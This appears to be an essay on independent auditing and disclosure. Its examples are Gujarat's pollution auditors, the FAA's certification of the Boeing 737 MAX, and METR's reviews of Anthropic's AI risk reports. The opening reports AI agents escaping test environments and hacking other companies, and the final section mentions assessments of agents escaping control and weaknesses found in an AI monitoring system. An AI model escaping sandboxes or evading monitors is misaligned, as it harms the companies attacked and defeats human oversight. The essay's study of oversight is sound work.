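In 2026 legislators had similar trouble with AI companies, which keep much of their evidence as trade secrets. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic replied two weeks later, but on 2 September Casar (2026), the congressman leading the request, told the company that it had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. Anthropic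 had said that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar pointed out that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs.

In November METR, an independent evaluator, published a redacted report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The journalist Kelsey Piper called on Congress to subpoena the company. Mowshowitz (2026) supported her proposal in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thought Congress should see the full report and whatever else Anthropic knew. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) He quoted METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

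A legislature may get little by asking for information. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, and she accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish the report was no reason to keep it from his committee. His argument is sound, but if he got the report on those terms, he would be in much the same position as Wyden.

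A congressional committee can demand documents and testimony, and a company that refuses risks being held in contempt. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers, and the power to subpoena, from 3 January 2027. Congress can also publish trade secrets more easily than classified information, because a committee that obtains trade secrets can generally decide what to release without asking the president.

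Anthropic worries about helping other developers partly for safety reasons, since faster competitors could make the technology more dangerous. But this concern applies mainly to the company's methods. A committee could keep those secret and still tell the public how large the speed-up was, how strong the evidence for it was, and whether the redacted findings made the risk look smaller or larger. It would need staff who could read the material and did not depend on AI companies for their next job. It would also need members who disagreed about AI, because a committee determined to beat China might treat evidence of rapid progress as a reason to go faster, much as the Joint Committee did with reactors.

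Such a committee could meet Thompson's test by announcing, before reading anything, what it would withhold and when it would publish the rest. Details of how a company trains its models probably lose most of their commercial value within a few years. Waiting that long would be acceptable for a slow-moving risk, but the report is about how quickly AI research is accelerating, and voters would need to know while there was still time to act.

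## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and who pays them

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, private auditors measure factories' pollution and report it to the state regulator. For almost twenty years each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. Researchers could find out how often the auditors told the truth because a second team can sample the same chimney or drain a few days later. The researchers could also test whether auditors became more honest when somebody else chose and paid them.

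### Audits that cost less than the tests

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how it worked. An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The auditor had no power to stop the pollution, but the Board could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

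The written rules were strict. Every team needed qualified engineers and scientists, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Auditors could take their own samples instead of trusting the plant's figures, whereas aviation regulators often have to trust a manufacturer's.

The prices suggest that many auditors did not do the work properly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The Board considered the reports so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board ignored them.

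### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board on 473 plants, mostly textile makers, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. During 2009 and 2010, 240 of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, selected at random, the researchers changed several things at once.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements during unannounced visits, called backchecks. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

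Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. About 56% of the backcheck readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 84% of the readings the auditors had reported, an excess of 29 percentage points. At the plants under the new system, the excess was 23 points (about 80%) smaller.

The auditors' figures for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, also looked invented. At plants that chose their own auditors, 73% of the reported readings lay between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. A figure just under the limit lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Under the new system, 39% of audits still reported readings in that range, compared with 14% of backchecks.

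The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was lower at plants under the new system than at the others by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

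The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The Board's penalties probably explain this, since honest audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up but posed little threat to plants slightly over the limit. When the Board's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

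### What a pass told the neighbours

At plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% over the particulates limit, while the backchecks found 59% over it. If the seven reported violators in every 100 plants really were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed, or 56%. A family living beside one of these plants would therefore learn almost nothing from hearing that it had passed, because the result should lower their estimate of the chance that it was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

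| Out of 100 audited plants | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | If false passes fell by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly over the limit | 59 | 59 |
| Reported over the limit | 7 | 48.6 |
| Passed, and within the limit | 41 | 41 |
| Passed, but over the limit | 52 | 10.4 |
| Chance that a plant that passed is over the limit | 56% | 20% |

With 80% fewer false passes, about 20% of the plants that passed (10.4 of 51.4) would be over the limit. The family could then learn something from a pass. They would also be far more likely to hear of a violation, since auditors would report nearly half of the plants as over the limit instead of 7%.

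The calculation treats the backchecks as correct, although pollution changes from day to day and the second team usually came a week or two after the auditor. It also assumes that auditors never failed a clean plant. If they sometimes did, more of the passes were false, so 56% is the lowest figure consistent with the data. The backchecked plants may not have been typical, because the researchers chose some of them to cover auditors who worked under both systems.

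The last column also assumes that the 80% fall, which the researchers estimated for all pollutants together, holds for particulates on their own. The estimated improvement was larger for air pollutants, so 20% may be too pessimistic. The column keeps the number of violators at 59, although some plants might clean up if they expected honest audits. Neither column covers the plants that submitted no audit, about three in ten each year.

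An audit report also contained measured concentrations, and the family could have learned more from those than from a pass. But if the auditor had made up the numbers, publishing the whole report would only have given the family more false information.

The backchecks did not require anyone to publish the audits. A second team could similarly retest the valves on the gas tank and tell the town only how far the failure rate it found differed from the inspectorate's. Residents would then have some evidence about whether to believe the inspectorate, and the file would stay secret.

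### Money, relationships and careers

The experiment cannot show which of the changes made auditors more honest, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old fee could not have afforded the tests, while one paid more but not backchecked could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings. With backchecks alone, plants would have gone on looking for lenient auditors.

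There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped when the bonus began. This evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else that happened then could have contributed. The researchers could rule out that the scheme worked simply by attracting better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the plant had not hired them.

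A reform in Italy makes it possible to study the effect of who chooses an auditor separately from the effect of who pays. Italian municipalities must have their budgets audited, and until 2011 mayors effectively chose the auditors. The national government then had auditors chosen by random draw but left the rules on pay unchanged. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared 5,603 municipalities, which switched at different times as their auditors' terms ended. After the switch, municipalities spent 9% more on repaying debt, and their budget surpluses, by the measure used in national fiscal rules, rose by 8%. They did this mainly by collecting more property tax, without raising tax rates or cutting spending.

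After the reform, the share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to below 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to about 1%. Budgets improved mainly where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, which suggests that local ties had made auditors more lenient. Their hopes of reappointment probably mattered too. Mayors had reappointed 57% of auditors for a second three-year term, and the reform had a larger effect where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was still in a first term and could be reappointed.

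Vannutelli also found larger improvements where auditors had more expertise, so choosing auditors at random could do harm if it replaced a knowledgeable auditor with an ignorant one. The study measured success by the national government's financial targets. Some residents may have preferred a mayor who did not chase unpaid taxes, so an auditor who no longer depends on the mayor does not necessarily represent the residents. In 2019 large municipalities negotiated the return of their power to choose the head of the audit committee.

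Money can also influence auditors and credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Pollution auditors in Gujarat also sold environmental advice, which gave them more income to protect. In 2010, 44% of the plants that chose their own auditors hired an environmental consultant, and on average they paid more for the advice than for the audit.

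The old arrangement in Gujarat is still common elsewhere. In the voluntary carbon offset market, a company pays for a project, such as protecting a forest, that is supposed to cancel out some of its emissions. The people running the project choose and pay the auditor who checks the claimed reductions. In 2025 Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 projects on the largest register, Verra, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025). They blamed the auditors' failures on economic incentives and an unconscious bias towards clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

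Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that the researchers picked the 95, out of 2,485 registered projects, because they already knew those projects had overstated their results. This is a fair objection to using the 95 to estimate how often audits fail. The cases show that a project can pass an audit while exaggerating its benefits, but unlike the Gujarat backchecks for particulates, they can't be used to calculate how reliable a pass is.

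### Can reputation keep a paid auditor honest?

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines whether reputation keeps auditors honest when plants choose them. Defenders of paid auditors can argue that it should, because nobody has a reason to believe an auditor known to lie, so a client with good results should pay more for one whom people trust. Of the 17 firms whose accuracy could be measured, 15 reported too little pollution on average, seven of them by too much to be explained by chance. The other two were roughly accurate.

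Honest auditors could therefore survive in this market, and they seemed to earn more. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. The more accurate firm's clients also faced about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as orders to close. The most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired trusted auditors to convince the Board that they were clean. The Board's head told the researchers that the Board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

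Reputation worked here to the extent that the Board knew which auditors to trust and a plant gained from the Board's trust. But most plants would have looked worse in an honest report, and they had plenty of lenient auditors to choose from. Reputation also did little for neighbours who didn't know what the Board knew. A family reading two reports with the same result could not have known that one came from an accurate firm and the other from a firm that made up its readings.

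Concern for reputation should do more to keep credit rating agencies honest than pollution auditors, because a few large agencies dominate the market and everybody can eventually see which borrowers default. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but they think the American experience before the 2008 financial crisis shows that this incentive is not enough without regulation.

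The argument is weaker still when the ratings are secret. American life insurers must hold more capital, money set aside to cover losses, if they own riskier bonds. Regulators generally judge the risk by a bond's credit rating, and they accept "private letter" ratings, which the agency discloses only to the investor who pays for them. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) reports that insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Among bonds rated as relatively safe, those with private ratings defaulted as often as publicly rated bonds about three steps lower on the rating scale, which is the distance from A to BBB.

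Earlier research had found that agencies paid by investors gave more cautious ratings than agencies paid by issuers. These insurers were investors too, but a generous rating reduced the capital they had to hold. Changing who pays therefore helps only if the new payer wants an accurate assessment. Much of the risk falls on the insurers' customers, who rely on the companies to pay pensions and claims decades later and cannot see the ratings.

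Insurers say they use private ratings to protect sensitive information. Drexler and Polacek tested this by looking at a change in the capital rules that raised costs more for some insurers than for others. If confidentiality were the only reason, both groups should have used private ratings about equally, but the insurers facing larger increases turned to them more. Drexler and Polacek add that privately rated bonds pay higher interest partly because they are difficult to sell, so comparing interest rates alone would exaggerate how inflated the private ratings are.

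Researchers at Columbia University also found that private ratings were more inflated and less accurate than public ones, according to Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The rating agency KBRA disputed their conclusions in *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing*. In 2023, smaller specialised firms rated about 7,000 private securities, while the three largest and best-known agencies rated roughly 1,000, according to Institutional Investor's *Study says life insurers may need 45b more capital*.

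Regulators have had some trouble challenging the ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates the state regulators, once compared private ratings for 109 securities with ratings by its own staff. The private ratings averaged three steps higher, but the association retracted the comparison after the industry objected, The Royal Gazette reported. Since January 2026, regulators have been able to contest a rating they consider unreasonable. This resembles a backcheck in Gujarat, except that the colleges there could measure the pollution, while the regulators' staff make a second estimate of a future risk.

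### After the experiment

The Board adopted much of what the researchers had tested. Its leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one. The plants pay for their audits again, but an auditor's fee no longer depends on pleasing them.

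The permanent scheme may not work as well as the experiment. J-PAL's account of it does not mention the accuracy bonus or give new measurements of the audits' honesty. Duflo and colleagues had warned that results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors, which they had little time to do in a two-year experiment.

Gujarat also relies less on auditors' visits than it once did. Many plants now have devices that continuously send readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator. The regulator no longer has to judge a whole season from one day's visit, though it still has to make sure that nobody tampers with the devices. In Surat, researchers used the devices to test a market in which plants trade permits to pollute. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under the ordinary rules.

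In 2017 the neighbouring state of Maharashtra began to inform the public directly by publishing online ratings of large plants, from one to five stars, based on government tests of their particulate emissions. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that a plant with a public rating is more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. A star rating contains less information than the measurements, but neighbours can use it to compare the local plant with others and ask why the regulator tolerates a bad one.

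On 29 August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for certified environmental auditors, who will supplement the work of the pollution boards. The rules provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries can also hire auditors to check their own compliance. This does no harm if a company only wants advice on where it is breaking the rules. But if a pollution board relied on these auditors' reports, the auditors would have the same reason to report low readings as Gujarat's auditors had before 2015.

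## The aviation regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX

No aviation regulator can test every part of an airliner itself, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could sample a factory's smoke in a day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new design is safe enough to carry passengers, but it leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Passengers never see the design data, which manufacturers keep confidential. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators then found that the FAA had not properly understood the software that forced both planes down.

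### How the FAA delegates its checks

Before an airline can fly a new model, the manufacturer must show that the design complies with safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. American law lets the FAA delegate much of its role, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Under a programme dating from 2005, a company such as Boeing sets up a unit of employees who act for the FAA. During the MAX project, these employees were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid their salaries, which gave them a conflict of interest much like that of Gujarat's auditors.

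The programme was meant to let companies check familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA concentrated on new or safety-critical ones. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's emails and presentations.

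The DOT's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that the transportation secretary appointed, counts the tasks slightly differently, with 35 of 93 delegated at first. It explains that the balance shifted with the FAA's confidence in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. That is a sensible way to use a limited staff, provided the confidence does not rest mainly on what the company says.

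The FAA also had less to examine than it would for an entirely new plane. It had first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing applied to amend that certificate, so the FAA looked only at the changes and what they affected. Boeing's description of the changes therefore helped determine what the FAA examined.

### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the plane stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to prevent this. The plane had two sensors, one on each side, that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down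 without any command from the pilot.

If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could bring it back up with switches on their controls, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would push the nose down again. To stop MCAS, they had to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The difference matters because engineers decide how much backup a system needs based on how bad its failure would be. One sensor may be enough if pilots can reliably correct a fault within four seconds, but a fault that could destroy the plane should only be possible if more than one part breaks.

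The 10-second result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, though at least four authorised representatives knew about it. No rule required Boeing to pass it on.

Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing officials mentioned MCAS to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but emphasised the engines and other differences from the older 737. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that emphasising it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

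### The change in 2016

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds, because the plane did not yet meet the FAA's requirements for handling near a stall. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most MCAS could move the stabiliser, while the final version could move it 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The stabiliser could move slightly less than five degrees in that direction, so two activations could move it to its limit if the pilots did not counteract them. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

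AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which summarises a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, says Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the change. Some people at the FAA learned of the change anyway, according to Courthouse News. The table combines the inspector general's findings with those of the House Transportation Committee.

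| Who | What they knew before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | He approved the change, but later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or about the 10-second test |
| FAA flight-test staff | They knew about the change |
| FAA engineers responsible for certification | They did not know about the change |
| FAA officials who approved the pilots' manual | They did not know about the change |
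| Airline pilots | Most did not know that MCAS existed |

Whether the FAA knew therefore depends on which of its staff are meant. Passengers depend on the agency as a whole, so what its flight-test staff knew did not help them if the engineers reviewing the design had never heard it.

Pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Hours after Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove references to the system, and the FAA agreed. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

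Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down the differences between the MAX and the previous 737. Under a 2011 contract, it would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per plane if the FAA had required pilots to train in a simulator before switching to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved training on a computer instead, and estimated that it would take about two hours.

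### Two crashes, and what the FAA knew between them

On 28 October 2018 a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off with a newly installed, faulty sensor, and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser. On the plane's next flight, the following morning, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

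The pilots on the earlier flight overcame the failure, but the second crew had to diagnose it amid other confusing warnings, without a manual that described MCAS. The alert that should have warned them that the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing had discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised representative had agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the crash.

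In November the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS, although a draft had. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, after some asked about it. In December Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 change. That month the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the MAX fleet's lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

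This decision was less reckless than the total suggests. If the fleet flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, and the agency could reasonably have expected a repair much sooner. According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the FAA's steps were in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, though with some weaknesses.

But passengers could have used the estimate. Dougherty thinks people can accept a risk if they know roughly how likely and how bad it is, and the FAA had figures for both about three months before the second crash. Publishing them would have revealed nothing about how to build a plane. Some passengers might still have flown on the MAX, and others might have booked a different model. The estimate became public at a House hearing in December 2019.

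On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Another false reading had activated MCAS four times. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Only eight of the people on the Ethiopian flight were American citizens. Most of the others could not vote for the Congress that oversees the FAA, so the FAA had a weak mandate to act for them. Their own countries' regulators could ground the plane once they suspected a problem, but had relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of the design.

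### What the FAA would have had to check

Boeing withheld important information, and the FAA could not have discovered the 10-second result by carefully reading the documents it received. It would have had to run its own simulator test with a false sensor reading, all the resulting alarms and ordinary airline pilots, and to control the conditions. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, which the FAA ran before letting the MAX return to service.

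The FAA lacked people to examine additional documents, so receiving more would not have been enough. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' regulators found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). The agency needed someone who could trace one false reading through the whole plane and check what the pilots would see, hear and feel at the same moment. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from having a modern alerting system that helps pilots deal with several warnings at once, by arguing that it would be impractical and expensive. Judging that argument required understanding both the technology and how pilots behave.

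In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After a test flight in June 2016, one representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing colleagues discounted them, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. To learn about such objections, the FAA would have had to question representatives without their managers present and read their internal complaints, including any that Boeing considered settled.

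FAA staff faced pressure as well. The House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed. A manager may have good reasons for overruling an expert, so to judge these decisions, someone outside the chain of command would have had to read both sides' arguments.

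Finally, nobody reopened the approval when MCAS changed. Before certifying the MAX, the FAA should have compared the software Boeing intended to install with the version in the safety analysis, and required a new analysis if they differed. An inspectorate that had approved the gas tank's valves at one pressure would need to check them again if the company raised the pressure, and AI systems likewise need another check if developers update them after a test. This was probably the easiest of the four failures to prevent, because noticing the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees took no great expertise and the FAA's flight-test staff already knew that MCAS had changed.

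### The case for delegation

Manufacturers' engineers usually know a new plane better than anyone at a regulator can, and regulators around the world delegate some checks to them. The DOT Special Committee called the American system effective and pointed to its safety record. American airlines had 80.9 deaths per 100 million passengers boarded in 1996 and 0.6 in 2019.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement. The first year was unusually bad, with hundreds of deaths in a few crashes. The last figure leaves out the 346 people who died on the MAX, because they were on foreign airlines. Even so, the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) cites an FAA estimate that the risk of a fatal airline accident in the United States had fallen by 95% since 1997.

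This is strong evidence that flying can become very safe under a system that relies heavily on delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation made flying safe, since technology, training and procedures also improved. It is also a poor test of whether the system can catch a dangerous flaw in a new model before passengers board it, because most flights are on older designs with long records.

The Special Committee also asked experts whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for an entirely new certificate, and all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane told a Senate committee that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let the MAX avoid many safety rules introduced since 1967. The Special Committee recommended more attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of a plane. Such interaction was much of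 the problem with MCAS.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in a 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Republican leaders on the House committee had already defended the FAA on the same grounds, according to AJOT. The Democrats' report concluded instead that a system that had approved such a plane needed repair. Following the rules may excuse an individual official, but it gives passengers no reason to be reassured, because the procedure worked as intended and still approved the MAX.

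Ending delegation would not have solved the problem either. If the FAA had kept all 91 tasks, its few specialists would have had less time for each and would have read many of the same Boeing documents. The FAA would have done more good by keeping the review of MCAS and a few other critical systems, and testing those systems independently.

### The reform law and the court cases

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues Boeing had to fix, followed by MCAS's repeated activation. The new software compares both sensors and does not keep pushing the nose down.

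Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilot, and about later changes to those systems. The FAA must approve each employee whom a company chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Before delegating decisions about a critical system, the agency must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. These rules address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but the FAA still needs enough experts to use the information it receives.

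The FAA still delegates some of its work to Boeing. In 2019 it took over from Boeing the final inspection and approval of each finished MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do this again every other week. The DOT inspector general's 2021 audit made 14 recommendations, and the inspector general's office still lists two as open. One would update the rule for changed versions of existing models, under which the FAA certified the MAX. The other would require the FAA group that evaluates pilot training to document its approvals formally. Both concern areas where the FAA's handling of MCAS was weakest.

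The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to postpone the prosecution without first consulting the victims' families. In 2024 it said that Boeing had broken the agreement. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and the department would drop the charge. The new deal let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

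The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said he had no authority to reject the deal, though he thought it failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that the department had consulted them adequately about the second deal, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal. It considered their objections to the first deal moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The same court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was premature, as their lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The court declined to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*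 (2026).

The families have had more success suing for damages. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that in August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the crash in Ethiopia. Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that his widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing accept full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time.

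## METR's assessment inside Anthropic in 2026

METR, a nonprofit, examined the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This matters to people who have no dealings with either organisation, because a company whose models help to build the next ones could advance faster than governments can respond. Unlike the FAA, which had the legal power to keep the 737 MAX on the ground but used it late, METR could not stop anything and saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. METR published its estimates, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

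### METR's earlier reviews

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI models can do. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR has worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have also given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for the use of their models.

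METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed. METR had read drafts with and without redactions, so it could see what Anthropic had cut from the public version. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again reading an unredacted version, and thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

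METR was much more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough, and that people seldom answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

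METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have the right conclusion but would not know that Anthropic had argued for it badly, which matters because the company will write many more such reports.

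METR also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do the research by itself. The assessment that began in August addressed this possibility.

In its updated May review, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, but METR did not review whether the company was right to leave this evidence out.

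METR handled redactions better in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risk that AI agents would escape control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated at the start that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets and helps readers judge how much of the case they can see.

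METR has sometimes tested systems directly instead of relying on a company's account of them. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### Eleven weeks at the company

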